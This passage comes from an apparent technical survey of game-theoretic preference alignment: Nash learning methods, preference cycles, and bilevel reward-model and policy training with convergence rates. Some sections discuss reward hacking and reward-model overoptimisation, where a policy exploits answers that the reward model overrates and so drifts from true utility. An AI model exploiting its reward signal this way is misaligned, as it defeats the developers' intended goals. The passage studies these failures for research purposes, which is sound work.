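| Best-of-Nash | 73.5% | 68.8% | 48.8% |
| Nash Mirror Descent | 73.1% | 67.8% | 46.7% |

With 100 prompts per dataset, each figure has a standard error of up to 5 points. The gains over the starting model are still clear, but the differences between the two methods could be noise. On TLDR, the win rate of Best-of-Nash rose steadily up to 64 samples, with no sign of reward hacking. However, 64 samples may be too few to reveal reward hacking, and a win rate against one reference answer does not measure exploitability.

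### Choosing which answers to compare

If the reference policy rarely produces the informative answers, a learner can go looking for them. Nan and colleagues, who showed that INPO may need a number of samples exponential in 1/β, propose Exploratory Nash Preference Optimization (ENPO) as a remedy. Each round has three steps:

1. Draw pairs of answers, one from an earlier policy and one from a separate "explorer" policy, and estimate how often each answer beats the current policy.
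2. Fit the next policy to the mirror descent update, with an extra term that raises the probability of answers the policy has just produced. This term keeps the new policy close to the last one.
3. Choose the next explorer. It is the policy on whose answers the new policy could still disagree most with some alternative, relative to how tightly the data so far constrain that disagreement.

The third step directs the search towards possible opponents. In the game of X, Y and Z, it would keep Y in the comparisons as long as the margin between Y and Z was uncertain. Exploration methods for a single reward look for answers that might be excellent, and Y is not one of them.

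Nan and colleagues prove that ENPO's regret grows as √T. The bound depends on β roughly as 1/β², apart from a coefficient for how hard the policy class is to explore, so the dependence is no longer exponential. Round t uses about t³ comparisons, or a million in round 100. Measured per comparison, the error shrinks like n^(−1/8), so halving it takes 256 times as much data. They did not try to optimise this rate. A second algorithm has regret of order log T if the learner can solve a full game in every round.

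The version for language models, DENPO, replaces the search for an explorer with an approximation that takes little compute. Nan and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three iterations, with three runs per setting. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the best DENPO setting had a length-adjusted win rate of 47.9%, against 45.8% for the best INPO setting and 28.6% for the starting model. DENPO reached 47.9% with the weakest penalty and largest step size, where INPO scored only 26.8%.

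In theory, exploration should matter most when the penalty is weak. But the step size changed along with β, and DENPO's extra term is meant to stabilise large steps, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of better exploration from that of steadier updates. The training preferences also came from a reward model, which cannot produce cyclic preferences.

### One comparison at a time

The fast rates for mirror descent and extragradient methods are proved for a learner that has each answer's exact win rate. A real comparison yields one noisy outcome for one pair of answers, and this changes which rates are possible.

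The achievable convergence rate depends on whether each player sees the other's answer. Hait and colleagues cite a 2025 result that, if players see only their own payoffs, the latest policies cannot converge faster than t^(−1/3) in expectation or t^(−1/4) with high probability. (Maiti, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics*, reach t^(−1/4) under different feedback, where players learn the expected payoff of their whole mixed strategies.) In preference learning, the developer generates both answers and sees both. Hait and colleagues prove that t^(−1/2) is then achievable with high probability.

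Their algorithm estimates the table of win rates, solves the estimated game with a penalty, and plays each solution for twice as long as the one before. The penalty keeps every answer's probability above zero, so answers like Y still appear now and then. Mixing in some uniformly random answers would also do that, but they show that it gives only t^(−1/4).

With d possible answers, their bound on the duality gap is of order d²/√t. *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (Zhang, 2026) improves this to √(d/t), up to logarithmic factors, which matches the lower bound for zero-sum games in general. Like the 2025 method of Cai and colleagues, Zhang's algorithm plays a running average of internal policies. The samples therefore come from the average, but the updates depend on how the internal policies would do against each other. When the distributions of the average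 and the internal policies differ a lot, the algorithm takes smaller steps and gives the new internal policies less weight in the average.

So linear convergence applies to computing an equilibrium from a known preference function, not to learning one from comparisons. With a thousand answers and a target gap of 0.01, the √(d/t) rate implies roughly ten million comparisons for a single prompt, whichever update rule the developer uses. The constants in the proof make the requirement even larger. With three answers and 90% confidence, the first phase of Zhang's algorithm takes at least seven million comparisons and guarantees only that the gap falls from 1 to one half. A neural network can do better by generalising from one answer or prompt to another, but the theorems do not cover that. They also assume that errors average out over repeated comparisons, which is not true of a judge model's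 systematic mistakes.

### Overconfident verdicts on similar answers

*S-SPPO* is about errors in the estimated preference between answers that mean the same thing. SPPO's regression target for log(π(y)/π_t(y)) is η(P̂(y beats π_t) − 1/2), and P̂ usually comes from a small judge model. P̂ should be close to 1/2 when comparing two such answers, but the researchers found that PairRM, a judge with 0.4 billion parameters, often gave one a decisive win even when a text-embedding model scored their similarity above 0.9.

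At the start of an iteration the log-ratio is zero, so the size of the update is proportional to the judge's margin. With η = 1,000, a 95% preference for one answer sets the target at 450, while a tie sets it at zero. The policy has to raise the probability of one answer and lower that of its near-copy, but it can learn only from incidental differences between them. Self-play repeats this with new answers in every iteration.

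The main fix shrinks the margin by the similarity S of the two answers:

P̂_c − 1/2 = (1 − S)(P̂ − 1/2).

A 95% verdict becomes 54.5% at S = 0.9 and 86% at S = 0.2. A second term in the loss pushes apart the policy's internal representations of the two answers so that it can still tell them apart.

The results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct were:

| Benchmark | Method | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 |
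|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-adjusted | SPPO | 35.7% | 42.2% | 44.8% |
| | S-SPPO | 38.2% | 44.8% | 47.5% |
| Arena-Hard | SPPO | 31.0 | 30.1 | 29.8 |
| | S-SPPO | 30.0 | 30.6 | 31.5 |
| MT-Bench, out of 10 | SPPO | 8.01 | 7.97 | 7.93 |
| | S-SPPO | 8.03 | 8.21 | 8.22 |

Shrinking the margins alone reached 46.2% on AlpacaEval, and the second term alone reached 45.2%, so shrinking the margins accounts for more of the gain. The paper calls SPPO's decline on Arena-Hard a severe collapse, which is too strong for a drop of 1.2 points. SPPO kept improving on AlpacaEval, and with a Mistral model it also improved on Arena-Hard. The mechanism is plausible and the fix seems to help, but these figures show mild degradation at most.

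Because similarity is the same in both directions, the adjusted win rates for a pair still add to one, and the average policy still converges at the 1/√T rate, but to the equilibrium of the adjusted game. If A and B have a similarity of 0.5 and other pairs have none, the equilibrium moves from (0.50, 0.20, 0.30) to (0.59, 0.24, 0.18), and its true exploitability is 0.018 instead of zero. The adjustment is right if the judge's margin was noise, but wrong for two solutions to an arithmetic problem that differ in one digit, which an embedding model may score as nearly identical although only one is correct.

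### Getting the majorities right

The transfer bound limits the loss from an estimation error. Another kind of result, about which answers the equilibrium contains, tolerates more error. In *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) replace the payoff P(y beats y') with Ψ(P(y beats y')), where Ψ is an arbitrary function, and ask which choices of Ψ preserve good properties of the equilibrium. An imperfect preference function can be seen as the true one distorted by some Ψ. They assume no exact ties and no KL penalties.

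If some answer beats every other head to head, they prove that the equilibrium always gives it, for every set of preferences, exactly when

Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(1/2) for t ≥ 1/2, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for t < 1/2.

An estimated preference function only has to get the majorities right. If it turns every 51% preference into 99%, it is off by 0.48, but the equilibrium stays the same. Turning 51% into 49% can change the equilibrium completely, though the transfer bound limits the resulting loss to at most 0.02.

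When no answer beats all the others, the natural generalisation is the Smith set, the smallest group whose members each beat every answer outside it. In the A, B, C example it contains all three answers, and adding gibberish would not enlarge it. For a Ψ that is continuous at one half, the equilibrium stays inside the Smith set if and only if Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2). For an estimate, this means P̂(y beats y') and P̂(y' beats y) must add to one. Shi and colleagues note that several preference models in use, including the one that Munos and colleagues trained, are not guaranteed to satisfy this condition.

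A judge sensitive to the order of the answers can break the condition. Suppose three answers form a cycle with 70% majorities, and a fourth loses to each of them by 48% to 52%. The judge understates the preference for the answer listed first, scoring it 0.6 when 70% of people prefer it, 0.2 when 30% do, 0.45 when 48% do and 0.5 when 52% do. An even mixture of the first three answers then scores only (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.2)/3, or 0.43, against any one of them. The fourth answer scores 0.45 against each, so the first player's equilibrium policy always gives the fourth answer, even though most people prefer any of the others to it. Querying the judge in both orders and averaging the results removes the problem but doubles the number of queries.

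### How often preferences cycle

If one answer usually beats all the others, the equilibrium is a single answer and there is much less reason to solve a game. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) study how often this happens. With three answers, about 6% of the possible ways to divide a population among the six rankings produce a cycle. With n answers and at least three annotators who rank them at random, the probability of at least one cycle approaches one exponentially fast in n. The probability that one answer beats all the others falls towards zero, at a rate that ranges from 1/√n for three annotators to nearly 1/n for many.

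The second result is more relevant, since a cycle among poor answers does not affect an equilibrium that never uses them. Both results come from models of random rankings, not from data about people. In the more general model, each answer has a weight, and an annotator builds a ranking by repeatedly picking from the remaining answers with probability proportional to weight. The chance that a random person ranks one answer above another is then its weight divided by the sum of the two weights. This is the Bradley-Terry formula, so the population as a whole has no cycles. The cycles in the theorem are sampling noise that arises because a fixed number of annotators judges an ever larger set of answers. Asking more people would remove them unless answers tie.

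The theorem also requires the weights to stay within fixed limits, so it doesn't cover a set of answers that are mostly gibberish with a few good ones. Measured preferences would be better evidence, but the cycles Pásztor and colleagues counted came from five reward models, not from people. We still know little about how often real populations lack a single best answer to a prompt.

### Randomised answers for a divided population

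Liu, Long and colleagues prove that when no answer beats all the others and there are no ties, the unpenalised equilibrium uses at least three answers. They present this as a way to preserve minority preferences without adding a diversity term. Fully optimising against a reward model instead leads to a single answer, even if a majority would prefer another.

There is a good argument for this when preferences cycle, because any single answer a developer picks overrules a majority who prefer another. In the A, B, C example, 60% of people never get their favourite if the policy always answers A. The equilibrium gives each group its favourite at least 20% of the time, and no other policy has majority support against it.

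However, the probabilities do not match the sizes of the groups. The 35% of people who like B best get it 20% of the time, while the 25% who like C best get it 30% of the time. The equilibrium depends on the margins between answers and is not defined to give proportional representation. A user who asks once also sees only one answer drawn from the mixture. Randomising has no appeal for a question with a correct answer, and Liu, Long and colleagues make their case mainly for prompts that ask for opinions.

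The more serious objection is that the equilibrium randomises because preferences form cycles, not because people disagree. If 51% prefer one of two answers and 49% prefer the other, the minority's answer gets zero probability. Shi and colleagues consider an alternative goal, preference matching, in which each answer's probability is proportional to exp(r(y)) under the Bradley-Terry model, where r(y) is the answer's reward. In this example, the two answers would get probabilities of 51% and 49%.

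It has been proved that no game of the usual kind makes the target distribution the unique equilibrium for every target. The theorem covers any payoff that is constant when an answer is compared with itself and otherwise depends smoothly on the ratio of the two answers' target probabilities. A payoff that also depends on the total number of answers can do it, but for text nobody knows that number.

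The theorem does not cover KL penalties, and those can come close. With two answers and a uniform reference policy, the odds between them at the regularised equilibrium are exp((p − 1/2)/β), where p is the share of people who prefer the first:

| Share preferring the first answer | Its probability at β = 0.25 | At β = 0.01 | At β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 73% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 60% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
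| 90% | 83% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Ordinary RLHF matches the shares exactly at β = 1 if the reference policy is uniform and the Bradley-Terry reward model is correct. In both cases the penalty protects the minority only at strengths far above the 0.0006 to 0.008 that Munos et al., Pásztor et al. and Nan et al. used in their language-model experiments.

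## Reward model and policy as leader and follower

When developers refit a reward model on the policy's new answers, training again has two learners, the reward model and the policy. Bilevel methods can make either one the leader and the other the follower.

Let φ be the reward model's parameters and θ the policy's. Let V(φ, θ) be the policy's average reward minus its KL penalty, and let L(φ, θ) be the reward model's average prediction loss on human comparisons between the policy's answers.

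### Two orders of play

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *PARL*, put reward learning on top:

min over φ of L(φ, θ*(φ)), where θ*(φ) = argmax over θ of V(φ, θ).

The leader's loss depends on the answers a policy would give after training against the leader's reward. Updating the reward therefore changes both the leader's predictions and which answers people will compare.

STA-RLHF, which Makar-Limanov and colleagues introduced in 2024, reverses the order. According to the survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), it makes the language model the leader and the reward model the follower, and looks for a Stackelberg equilibrium by nested optimisation:

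max over θ of V(φ*(θ), θ), where φ*(θ) = argmin over φ of L(φ, θ).

Here the policy update has to account for the next reward model, while the reward model only fits the data it gets. The game of Gauthier, Bach and Jordan has the same leader and follower.

The two orders of play can have very different solutions. Suppose a prompt has two answers, A and B, 75% of people prefer A, and the reference policy gives each answer half the time. Let r be A's reward minus B's. If the policy leads, the reward model fits r = log 3 (about 1.10) to any policy that gives both answers. Since the policy cannot influence this reward, the game reduces to ordinary RLHF.

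If the reward model leads, it can lower its loss by changing the policy. When both sampled answers are the same, the loss is log 2 whatever the reward, because no model can predict a choice between identical answers. The loss is lower when A meets B, so the best reward for the leader is one that keeps the policy mixed:

| β | Policy leads: r | Policy's probability of A | Reward model leads: r | Predicted share preferring A | Policy's probability of A |
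|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 75% | 0.85 | 70% | 70% |
| 0.1 | 1.10 | over 99.99% | 0.15 | 54% | 81% |
| 0.01 | 1.10 | over 99.99% | 0.015 | 50.4% | 82% |

With a weak penalty, the leading reward model predicts almost no preference between the answers. Discarding identical pairs would fix the problem in this example. But with more answers, a leading reward model can still lower its loss by moving the policy towards answers whose comparisons are easy to predict.

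Chakraborty and colleagues argue that standard RLHF learns its reward from an incorrect objective because it ignores how the data depend on the policy. In this example, however, the reward model recovers people's preferences only if training ignores that dependence. Their argument is stronger when the reward model cannot fit all the comparisons, because it then matters which ones it gets wrong. In simulated robot tasks with artificial preference labels, their algorithm needed up to 63% fewer samples than earlier methods, so the extra term may help in practice even if its objective is questionable.

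### Where the inverse Hessian enters

The leader needs to know how its loss changes once the follower has adapted. Write partial derivatives as subscripts. With the reward model on top, the follower's optimum satisfies V_θ(φ, θ*(φ)) = 0 for every φ. Differentiating this condition with respect to φ gives

V_θφ + V_θθ · dθ*/dφ = 0, so dθ*/dφ = −V_θθ⁻¹ V_θφ.

By the chain rule, the leader's full gradient is

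dL/dφ = L_φ − V_φθ V_θθ⁻¹ L_θ.

The first term is the one used in ordinary reward-model training. The second accounts for how a change in the reward changes the policy, and therefore the next comparisons. It contains the inverse of V_θθ, the Hessian of the policy's objective, which has 10^18 entries for a policy with a billion parameters.

In the two-answer example, let θ be the log-odds of A and p its probability. Then V_θ = p(1 − p)(r − βθ), and the best response is θ* = r/β. At that point V_θθ = −βp(1 − p) and V_θr = p(1 − p), so dθ*/dr = 1/β. Without any penalty, the best policy jumps from B to A as r crosses zero and is constant elsewhere, so it has no useful derivative.

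When the policy leads and the reward model follows, the policy's gradient is V_θ − L_θφ L_φφ⁻¹ V_φ. Standard iterative RLHF omits the second term. The Hessian is now that of the reward model's loss. It is singular because adding a constant to all the scores leaves the loss unchanged, but a small penalty on the parameters fixes this. With a linear reward model, the penalty makes the follower's problem strongly convex, so this order is easier to analyse in that respect. The rates below are all for the order in which the reward model leads.

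PARL's algorithm follows the implicit gradient directly. After T reward updates, the average squared gradient is of order 1/T. The proof assumes a unique best policy, a Hessian whose eigenvalues stay away from zero, and exact derivatives, so it gives no sample count. (The Hessian formula that Chakraborty and colleagues print also lacks a term, the outer product of the first derivatives of the log-probability. The theorem does not depend on the formula, but an implementation would.)

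They also assume the Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition, which recurs throughout this literature. It requires the squared gradient to be at least a fixed multiple of the shortfall from the best value, so gradient ascent converges linearly and cannot stop at a suboptimal point. The two-answer policy violates this condition because the factor p(1 − p) makes the gradient tiny when p is close to zero, however much reward the policy is missing.

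### The best rates so far

Two methods from 2026 have the strongest guarantee. Both need about 1/ε² samples, up to logarithmic factors, to bring the expected squared gradient of the leader's objective down to ε, and they avoid the inverse Hessian.

Gaur, Saxena and Aggarwal (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity Analysis For First Order Bilevel Reinforcement Learning*, use a finite difference. For a small c, let θ_c maximise V − cL. This policy trains on the same reward with a slight extra incentive to lower the reward model's loss. Its first-order condition gives (θ_c − θ*)/c ≈ V_θθ⁻¹ L_θ, so the troublesome term is approximately

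−[V_φ(φ, θ_c) − V_φ(φ, θ*)]/c.

Each V_φ is the average gradient of the reward over one policy's answers. Dividing by c magnifies the sampling error. With independent samples for the two policies, the variance is of order 1/(c²n) for n samples. The squared bias is of order c², so keeping both near ε requires c² to be about ε and n about 1/ε². The earlier penalty method in *On The Sample Complexity Bounds In Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes about 1/ε reward updates with about 1/ε² samples each, so it needs about 1/ε³ samples in all.

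Gaur and colleagues evaluate both policies on the same trajectories, suitably weighted. The two sampling errors then nearly cancel, and their difference shrinks in proportion to c, so fixed or slowly growing batches are enough however small c becomes. The method also trains two critics, networks that estimate future reward, and controls the difference between their errors in the same way. The reward model, policies and critics all update once per iteration, with constant ratios between their step sizes.

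They prove that a strong enough KL penalty makes the policy's problem strongly convex (as a minimisation) within a small ball around the reference policy. This replaces the PL condition, which they do not assume, and they show that even smooth policies that give every action positive probability can have a suboptimal stationary point. The penalty must outweigh the reward's curvature and keep the best response within a quarter of the ball's radius. This is restrictive because language-model developers often use weak penalties so that the policy can move a long way. The theorem also needs a fixed set of features that exactly represents the value of every policy and reward that training might visit.

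Their experiments are small and do not include a language model. On a problem built to satisfy the assumptions, the squared gradient fell roughly as the theorem predicts. On a simulated walking task, the method achieved higher returns than an adapted version of the 2025 method across five seeds.

Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity*, use the exponential formula for the best policy. For single answers, differentiating the logarithm of that formula gives

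∇ log π*(y) = [∇r(y) − average of ∇r under π*] / β.

This replaces the whole chain of second derivatives. Tasks with several steps also need the gradient of future reward, which the method learns with a separate estimator. If the network cannot represent the exponential policy, a permanent error remains. The analysis also assumes that the policy's problem satisfies the PL condition and that the best policy has no other optima nearby, though it need not be unique overall.

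Much better exponents are unlikely without extra structure. Gaur and colleagues cite a 2026 lower bound by Ji that also grows as 1/ε², for stochastic first-order methods on a related class of bilevel problems.

### Penalties, samples and single loops

The finite difference comes from a line of penalty methods. Shen, Yang and Chen (2024), in *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF*, turn the two levels into one by minimising

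L(φ, θ) + λ [max over θ' of V(φ, θ') − V(φ, θ)].

The bracketed term is the gap between the policy's reward and the best achievable reward. Keeping this gap below δ requires λ of order 1/δ, or 1/√δ with another penalty based on the Bellman equation. For finite states and actions, Shen and colleagues prove that an approximate solution of the penalised problem is also an approximate solution of the original problem. Earlier work on general bilevel problems had assumed the property needed for this result. Their algorithm reaches a stationary point after about λ/ε updates, each with an inner loop of policy mirror descent. They also extend the method to followers who play a zero-sum game against each other. The penalty is then the Nikaido-Isoda function, another name for the duality gap.

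*Contextual Bilevel Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Alignment* (Thoma, Pasztor and colleagues, 2024) allows many followers with different preferences or circumstances, such as households responding to a tax. RLHF is the special case with one follower and no context. An entropy bonus makes each follower's best policy unique and differentiable. The leader needs only samples of the followers' behaviour and need not know how they learn. The leader reaches a stationary point after about 1/ε² updates with sampled gradients, or 1/ε with exact ones.

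Most of these methods solve the follower's problem afresh for each reward update. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that updates everything in a single loop. With a fixed entropy bonus, it needs about 1/ε³ samples. Shrinking the bonus to zero gives the first guarantee for the original problem without regularisation. That version needs about 1/ε^10 samples, or 10^20 at ε = 0.01 before constants, so its guarantee is mainly of theoretical interest.

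Their proof assumes that the Hessian is invertible for all values of the policy's parameters. The softmax table they analyse doesn't satisfy this assumption, because adding the same number to all the parameters for one state leaves the policy unchanged. Fixing one parameter per state removes this redundancy, but in the two-answer example the curvature still passes through zero away from the optimum. The proof would therefore need a weaker assumption to cover the softmax table. In experiments, the algorithm did better than comparable methods on a small grid world and in training a small language model to write cheerful tweets.

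All these guarantees are for stationary points, which can be far from the optimum. In the two-answer example at β = 0.1, the leader's gradient at r = 1.10 is about 0.00004. That reward would count as stationary at any realistic ε, although the leader's best choice is r = 0.15.

### Reduction to one level and global optima

Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *SAIL*, remove the follower with the substitution behind DPO, which expresses a reward through the policy that is optimal for it. This leaves one objective for the policy,

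J(θ) = E[log σ(β log(π_θ(w)/π_ref(w)) − β log(π_θ(l)/π_ref(l)))],

where w and l are the winner and loser of a comparison between two of the policy's own answers. The gradient is the usual DPO gradient plus a term for the changing data,

E[(∇ log π_θ(w) + ∇ log π_θ(l)) · log σ(...)],

with no Hessian and no inner loop. The substitution is exact only if the policy class contains the best policy for every reward under consideration.

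SAIL has the same objective as the game in which the reward model leads, so it is also biased towards mixed policies. In the two-answer example at β = 0.1, its optimal policy gives answer A 81% of the time. Repeated DPO on fresh comparisons omits the second term and would settle on a policy that gives A more than 99.99% of the time, as would RLHF with the correct reward.

Ding and colleagues gave no convergence rate. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave one in *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment* for log-linear policies, which model training only a network's last layer. They proved that J is strongly concave when β times the distance from the starting parameters is below about 0.174. Inside that region, the implied reward never predicts a preference stronger than 59%, so the guarantee covers only very mild updates. The condition is sufficient but may not be necessary.

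They also add a penalty on KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), the reverse of the usual direction. A strong enough penalty makes the objective strongly concave on a whole bounded set, and projected gradient ascent then finds its global optimum with about 1/ε samples, where ε is now the shortfall in the objective. The printed threshold for the penalty falls as the set grows, but the argument needs it to rise, so the formula probably contains a sign error. The result also applies only to the objective with the new penalty included.

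*On the Global Convergence of Online RLHF with Neural Parametrization* (Gaur, Bedi and colleagues, 2024) gives an earlier global guarantee for neural networks, with about 1/ε^3.5 samples. It uses a penalty method and assumes weak gradient domination, under which a small gradient of the reward loss implies a nearly optimal loss. The step from a stationary point to a global optimum is therefore largely an assumption. The loss also uses the predicted probability instead of its logarithm, so if 75% of people prefer A, the best fit to a fixed set of comparisons predicts that 100% do.

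In the table, ε is the squared gradient for stationary points and the shortfall in the objective for global optima. The table omits logarithmic factors.

| Method | Main assumption | Cost | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaur and colleagues, 2026 | Strong KL penalty; exact value features | 1/ε² samples | Stationary, for a policy near the reference |
| Saxena and colleagues | PL; locally isolated best policy | 1/ε² samples | Stationary, up to the network's error |
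| *On The Sample Complexity Bounds In Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* | PL | 1/ε³ samples | Stationary |
| Zeng and colleagues, fixed entropy bonus | PL; invertible Hessian | 1/ε³ samples | Stationary |
| Zeng and colleagues, vanishing bonus | PL that weakens with the bonus; invertible Hessian | 1/ε^10 samples | Stationary, without regularisation |
| Thoma and colleagues | Entropy bonus | 1/ε² leader updates | Stationary |
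| Shen and colleagues | Finite states and actions | λ/ε updates | Stationary, for the penalised problem |
| PARL | PL; unique best policy; invertible Hessian | 1/ε updates with exact derivatives | Stationary |
| SAIL with reverse-KL penalty | Log-linear policy in a bounded set | 1/ε samples | Global, for the altered objective |
| Online RLHF with neural networks, 2024 | Weak gradient domination | 1/ε^3.5 samples | Global |

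### Nested loops and separated timescales

Like the two-timescale theorem, bilevel methods that differentiate the follower's response require that response to be unique and to vary smoothly, because otherwise dθ*/dφ does not exist. The newer analyses require these properties only near the policies reached during training, and usually obtain them from a KL penalty or an entropy bonus.

A nested loop also separates timescales. The policy takes K steps while the reward model is held fixed, so K plays the same role as the ratio κ. Under the PL condition, K only needs to grow as log(1/ε). In Saxena and colleagues' method, ε = 0.01 requires about five policy updates per reward update, ignoring constants.

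Single-loop methods separate the timescales through their step sizes. Zeng and colleagues choose step sizes that imitate a nested loop. With a fixed entropy bonus, the policy's step shrinks as k^(−1/2) and the reward model's as k^(−2/3), so the ratio of the policy's step to the reward model's grows tenfold over a million iterations. Gaur and colleagues need only a constant ratio, provided the reward model learns slowly enough relative to the policy. When the policy leads, Gauthier and colleagues also derive the leader-follower structure from separated timescales, for example when developers train the reward model close to convergence between policy updates. *A Game Theoretic Framework for Model Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the general approach, in which the follower learns quickly and the leader slowly, for a game where either a policy or a learned model of its environment can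 lead.

Still, the bilevel formulation gives the slow learner a single fixed function to minimize, L(φ, θ*(φ)), whereas the two-timescale theorem has to assume that the slow learner converges. A leader that uses the full gradient of this function cannot cycle if its gradients are exact and its steps are small enough. Ordinary refitting can cycle even when every refit is perfect, as in the A, B, C example. The fixed function also makes explicit convergence rates possible. The guarantee for a single loop with shrinking steps, such as the one Zeng and colleagues use, keeps improving for as long as the loop runs, whereas a nested loop needs a target accuracy before training starts.

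## Retraining the reward model on the policy's own outputs

Standard iterative RLHF omits the term −L_θφ L_φφ⁻¹ V_φ from the policy's gradient. Gauthier and colleagues call this term the parameter-steering gradient. It measures how a change in the policy alters the next reward model, and how much reward the policy gains or loses as a result.

### The effective reward

The steering gradient is easier to understand through influence functions, a tool from robust statistics. Suppose we give one training example a little extra weight, ε. The reward model's best-fitting parameters then move by ε times

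I(y) = −L_φφ⁻¹ ∇ℓ(y),

where ℓ(y) is the loss on that example and ∇ is the gradient with respect to φ. If the policy gives an answer more often, that answer gets more weight in the next training set. Gauthier and colleagues use this to rewrite the steering gradient as an ordinary policy gradient in which each answer earns the bonus

s(y) = ḡ · I(y),

where ḡ is the average of ∇r over the policy's answers. The bonus is the rate at which the policy's average score would rise if the reward model saw y more often. A policy that foresees retraining therefore maximises the effective reward r(y) + s(y), with the usual KL penalty.

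With a squared-error loss against a true utility U, the bonus becomes

s(y) = −(r(y) − U(y)) · [ḡ · L_φφ⁻¹ ∇r(y)].

The bracket is positive if raising the score of y also raises the scores of the policy's usual answers. In that case, the bonus penalises overrated answers and favours underrated ones, which is why Gauthier and colleagues call an optimal policy self-correcting. For pairwise comparisons with a reference answer y', the error r − U becomes δ, the reward model's predicted probability that y beats y' minus the true probability.

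### Fast retraining is not enough

One of their toy problems shows what goes wrong without the bonus. Each answer is a vector y with true utility 10 · exp(−0.3d²), where d is its distance from a target 3.46 units from the origin. The reward model must be linear, r(y) = w · y, and a penalty of 0.1 times the squared length of y stands in for the KL penalty.

Suppose the reward model starts out pointing exactly at the target and refits instantly, so that its score for the current answer is always correct. The short-sighted policy still optimizes a score that grows in proportion to the length of y, so it lengthens y until the cost balances the slope, at a length of 4.99 and a true utility of only 5.0. A policy that accounted for the refitting would stop at a length of 3.35, with a utility of 9.96.

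The reward model makes no error on the policy's answer at either point, so retraining it faster would change nothing. The loop converges, as the two-timescale argument predicts, but the policy, which is the slow learner, follows the wrong gradient.

Gauthier and colleagues prove a similar result for a reward model that takes one gradient step per round. In their idealised version, the policy never leaves the reward model's initial direction and always overshoots the best point along it. Because the starting weights are random, that direction is also almost always somewhat wrong.

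Research on performative prediction, which studies models whose use changes the data they later receive, makes the same distinction. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a model stable if it is the best model for the data its own use produces. The performative optimum is the model that does best when each model is judged on the data its own use produces. According to *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023), repeated retraining converges linearly to a unique stable point if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model and the loss is smooth and strongly convex, but that point may not be the performative optimum.

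### When alignment collapses

Gauthier and colleagues use the term "alignment collapse" for the failure of short-sighted training to reach the Stackelberg equilibrium. They give two accounts of how it happens. In one, the policy exploits answers that the reward model overrates, and retraining on those answers reinforces the errors. In the other, retraining corrects the errors, but by then the policy is exploiting new ones.

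The second account seems more plausible if the labels are honest, because new comparisons of an overrated answer lower its score. Retraining would reinforce errors only if the reward model could not fit all the comparisons at once, so that correcting one score distorted others.

Their ablations support this. In a 10-dimensional problem, standard training ended far from the best utility when the reward model had two layers of 32 units, but using two layers of 256 units largely eliminated the collapse. Training the smaller network on every sample collected so far also brought the policy close to the optimum, whereas enlarging the store of recent samples from 1 to 500 did not consistently help. So collapse is most likely when the reward model cannot represent the true utility or loses what it learned from earlier samples, and developers can address both problems without changing the policy's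 objective.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports much the same with language models. The study ran four rounds of ordinary, short-sighted RLHF on a 410-million-parameter policy, with 70-million-parameter reward models and a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judges. In the first round, the gold score turned negative once the policy had moved far enough from its starting point. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at similar distances. The best results came from combining the comparisons from all rounds and restarting the policy from the original model each time.

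Continuing from the previous round's policy worked badly. In runs that trained on a sample of the old and new comparisons, the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds, although the same data worked well when the policy restarted. Wolf and colleagues attribute this partly to the policy's loss of randomness after long training. Some over-optimisation remained after four rounds with every method they tried, but results generally improved, so short-sighted retraining does not have to end in collapse, at least when the policy restarts each round.

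### Foresighted policy optimization

The proposed correction, foresighted policy optimization (FPO), adds γ times the steering bonus to the reward, where γ sets its strength. It comes in three forms:

| Form | Correction for answer y against y' | Needs true preferences to choose answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | ḡ · I(y, y') | Yes, and an inverse Hessian |
| Relaxed | −δ · [∇r(y) · ∇(r(y) − r(y'))] | Yes |
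| Lookahead | The relaxed form with an estimate of δ | No |

The relaxed form replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix, the best-fitting reward model with the current one, and the average gradient ḡ with the answer's own gradient. The result is how much one training step on an answer would change that answer's own score. Computing this takes only one extra gradient evaluation per answer, but δ contains the true preference, so a developer would have to know that preference for every candidate answer before choosing one.

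The lookahead form estimates δ from the last update of the reward model. If the update lowered the margin of y over y', the earlier margin was probably too large. People still have to label comparisons to train the reward model, but no more than in ordinary RLHF.

In the one training run that Gauthier and colleagues checked, the estimate had the same sign as the true δ for 92.7% of candidate answers, and for 99.6% of those with above-median errors. An earlier oracle-free version, from May 2026, left out δ and penalised every answer to which the reward model was sensitive. It beat standard training in only 140 of 275 decided comparisons, so the direction of the error seems to matter.

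### The experiments

In the 10-dimensional problem, standard training first moved towards the target and then drifted away, while the relaxed form converged close to it. Gauthier and colleagues ran 4,000 rounds, with 15 policy steps in each, and repeated the experiment with five random seeds.

The comparison is unfair because the relaxed correction contains the true utility. In the linear problem above, where γ is 0.1, the corrected objective near the target is about 1.2 times the true utility minus 0.2 times the learned reward, leaving out the cost term. The policy is therefore mostly maximizing the true utility directly, and a developer who could compute the true utility would not need a reward model. The 10-dimensional objective contains the same kind of term.

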